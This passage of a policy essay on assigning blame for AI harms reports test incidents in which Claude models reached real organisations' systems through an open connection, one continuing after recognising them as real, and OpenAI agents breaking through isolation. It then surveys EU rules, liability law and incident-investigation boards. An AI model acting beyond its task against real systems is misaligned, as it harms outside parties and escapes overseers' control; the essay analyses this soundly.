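On 30 July Anthropic, another AI developer, reported that its Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations during security tests. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found the cases in six of them. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error in a test environment run by another firm, Irregular, had left a connection open. TechFeed attributes the incidents mainly to that error, but one model, Claude Opus 4.7, continued after recognising that it had probably reached real systems.

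Both explanations can be true. Claude could not have reached anybody without the open connection, and it would have done less damage if it had stopped when it recognised where it was. There is a stronger case for calling the test set-up the cause here than in OpenAI's case, where the agents broke through the isolation themselves. Anthropic's models had also received false information. It is hard to blame a model for attacking a real company before it has any reason to think the company is real, but the false information does not excuse continuing once it has one.

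The two explanations support different rules. People who blame the set-up will want independent checks that a test environment is closed, and perhaps liability for the firm that runs it, while those who blame the model will want developers to show that the model stays within the limits of its task before anyone uses it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one test in 100 has an open internet connection by mistake, and that a model with an open connection goes beyond its task 20% of the time. In ordinary use the connection is always open, because customers want the model to use the internet.

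| Rule | Incidents per 10,000 tests | Incidents per 10,000 ordinary uses |
|---|---|---|
| No new rule | 20 | 2,000 |
| Mistaken connections become ten times rarer | 2 | 2,000 |
| Models go beyond their task ten times less often | 2 | 200 |

The rules work equally well in testing, but only the rule about models helps outside it. The table exaggerates the danger to customers, since ordinary tasks are less likely to lead a model to break into anything and developers add safeguards. But those safeguards must work for every customer, including those who switch them off.

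The real figure of six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, doesn't show how often models misbehave, because most of those runs may have had no open connection and so no opportunity to misbehave. It would be more useful to know what share of the models that recognised a real system then continued. According to TechFeed, Anthropic has asked METR to investigate.

### European rules for an uncertain cause

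Under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system must report a serious incident, such as a death or serious damage to property, once it has established a causal link with the system or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". The provider usually has up to 15 days after learning of the incident. For a death, the limit is 10 days, and the provider must report even if it only suspects a link. It can send an incomplete report first and add to it later.

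This low threshold makes sense because a provider that could wait for proof would seldom report a disputed case, and regulators would learn mostly about undisputed incidents. Its weakness is that the provider is the first to judge whether a link is reasonably likely, and a company that sincerely believes a user misused its product may decide that it is not.

To protect evidence, Article 73 also requires a provider to inform the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems must keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months. That would be long enough to investigate the invented payment, but Benavides's case took more than six years to reach a jury. Article 73 would probably not have covered the Hugging Face incident, because the main model was a prototype that OpenAI had not put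 on the market.

The revised Product Liability Directive deals with compensation. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products that go on the market after that date, including software and AI systems. An injured person must normally prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. The directive makes this easier in several ways:

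- A court must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence that the court has ordered it to produce, if the product broke a safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- A court must presume the causal link if the claimant has established a defect and the damage is typical of that defect.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, a court must presume the defect, the link or both, provided the claimant shows that they are likely.

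The company can rebut any of these presumptions. It can't reduce what it owes merely because a third party, such as a hacker, contributed to the damage, but a court may reduce the award if the injured person was at fault. An argument like OpenAI's about misuse would therefore still matter in Europe.

The directive compensates only people, so neither Hugging Face nor the building company could use it. It also covers claims against manufacturers and others who supply a product, and generally not those against a deployer that merely chooses careless settings. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped with claims against such deployers. If a claimant proved that a deployer or developer had broken a relevant duty, and it was reasonably likely that this had influenced the AI's output, the court could have presumed that the breach caused the output.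 The claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused the damage. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims against careless deployers now depend mostly on national law.

Since January 2026, California has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that another person or company was at fault.

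### Who would investigate

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman suggested in 2016 that an independent board, modelled on the NTSB, should investigate serious failures of algorithms. In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry an "ethical black box", which would log their sensor data and decisions much as a flight recorder logs a flight. The proposals complement each other, since a board without such records would have to rely on what companies chose to show it.

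The NTSB has already investigated an AI system. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged the safety operator, who had been looking at her phone and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The NTSB also named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. But it listed Uber's weak safety procedures and poor supervision of operators as contributing factors, and found that the software did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It made recommendations to Uber, the state of Arizona and the federal regulator.

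An AI board would need powers that METR lacked at OpenAI: to order a company to preserve a model, to choose which records to examine, and to publish without the company's approval. Companies would object, with some reason, that this would expose trade secrets, because a model's reasoning can reveal how its developer trained it. Air investigators handle a similar problem by keeping some material confidential and publishing their conclusions. Deciding which incidents to investigate would be harder, because airliners seldom crash but chatbots answer millions of people a day.

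Political support is another difficulty. The United States created a Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022 to study major cyberattacks. It had no power to demand evidence, and the new administration dismissed its members in January 2025.

### Whether disputes over blame have delayed AI rules

The best evidence of delay concerns Autopilot. In May 2016 a Tesla driver using it died when his car hit a truck in Florida. NHTSA, the federal car-safety regulator, closed its investigation the following January without finding a defect, and stressed that drivers had to stay attentive. In September 2017 the NTSB put part of the blame on the design. It recommended that manufacturers limit such systems to the roads they were designed for and improve how they detect inattentive drivers. Benavides died 19 months later near a junction, not on a motorway, so such a limit might have mattered.

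Tesla did not recall the cars until December 2023, after NHTSA had concluded that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. The recall covered about two million vehicles and mainly added warnings and checks through a software update. The belief that the driver was responsible, which NHTSA had relied on in 2017, is a better explanation than cost for the delay of more than six years, since the fix was cheap. Another explanation is that NHTSA had little data to challenge that belief for years, because it did not order companies to report crashes involving these systems until 2021.

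Elsewhere the dispute has not stopped reform. In October 2025, seven weeks after the Raines sued, California's governor signed a law requiring companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Legislators had introduced the bill in January, before Adam Raine died, and did not need to decide whether a chatbot had caused any particular death. OpenAI changed its testing rules and paused some training within weeks of the Hugging Face incident, although no law required it to.

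The European delays had other stated causes. The Commission said it postponed the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems mainly because the technical standards were not ready. The AI Liability Directive failed because governments and legislators disagreed about whether Europe needed another liability law, not about who had caused a particular accident.

Florida state senator Tom Leek tried to narrow liability while the Tesla appeal was pending. 凤凰网 reports that his bill to protect makers of advanced driving systems stalled in committee on 13 March 2026, and that he can introduce it again.

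The wider fear that developers, deployers and users will blame one another until legislators lose interest is still a prediction, and so is the business groups' claim that verdicts like the one against Tesla will discourage useful products. Testing the fear would require finding a specific AI rule that officials rejected because they could not tell who was at fault, then checking whether they adopted it after an investigation established who was.
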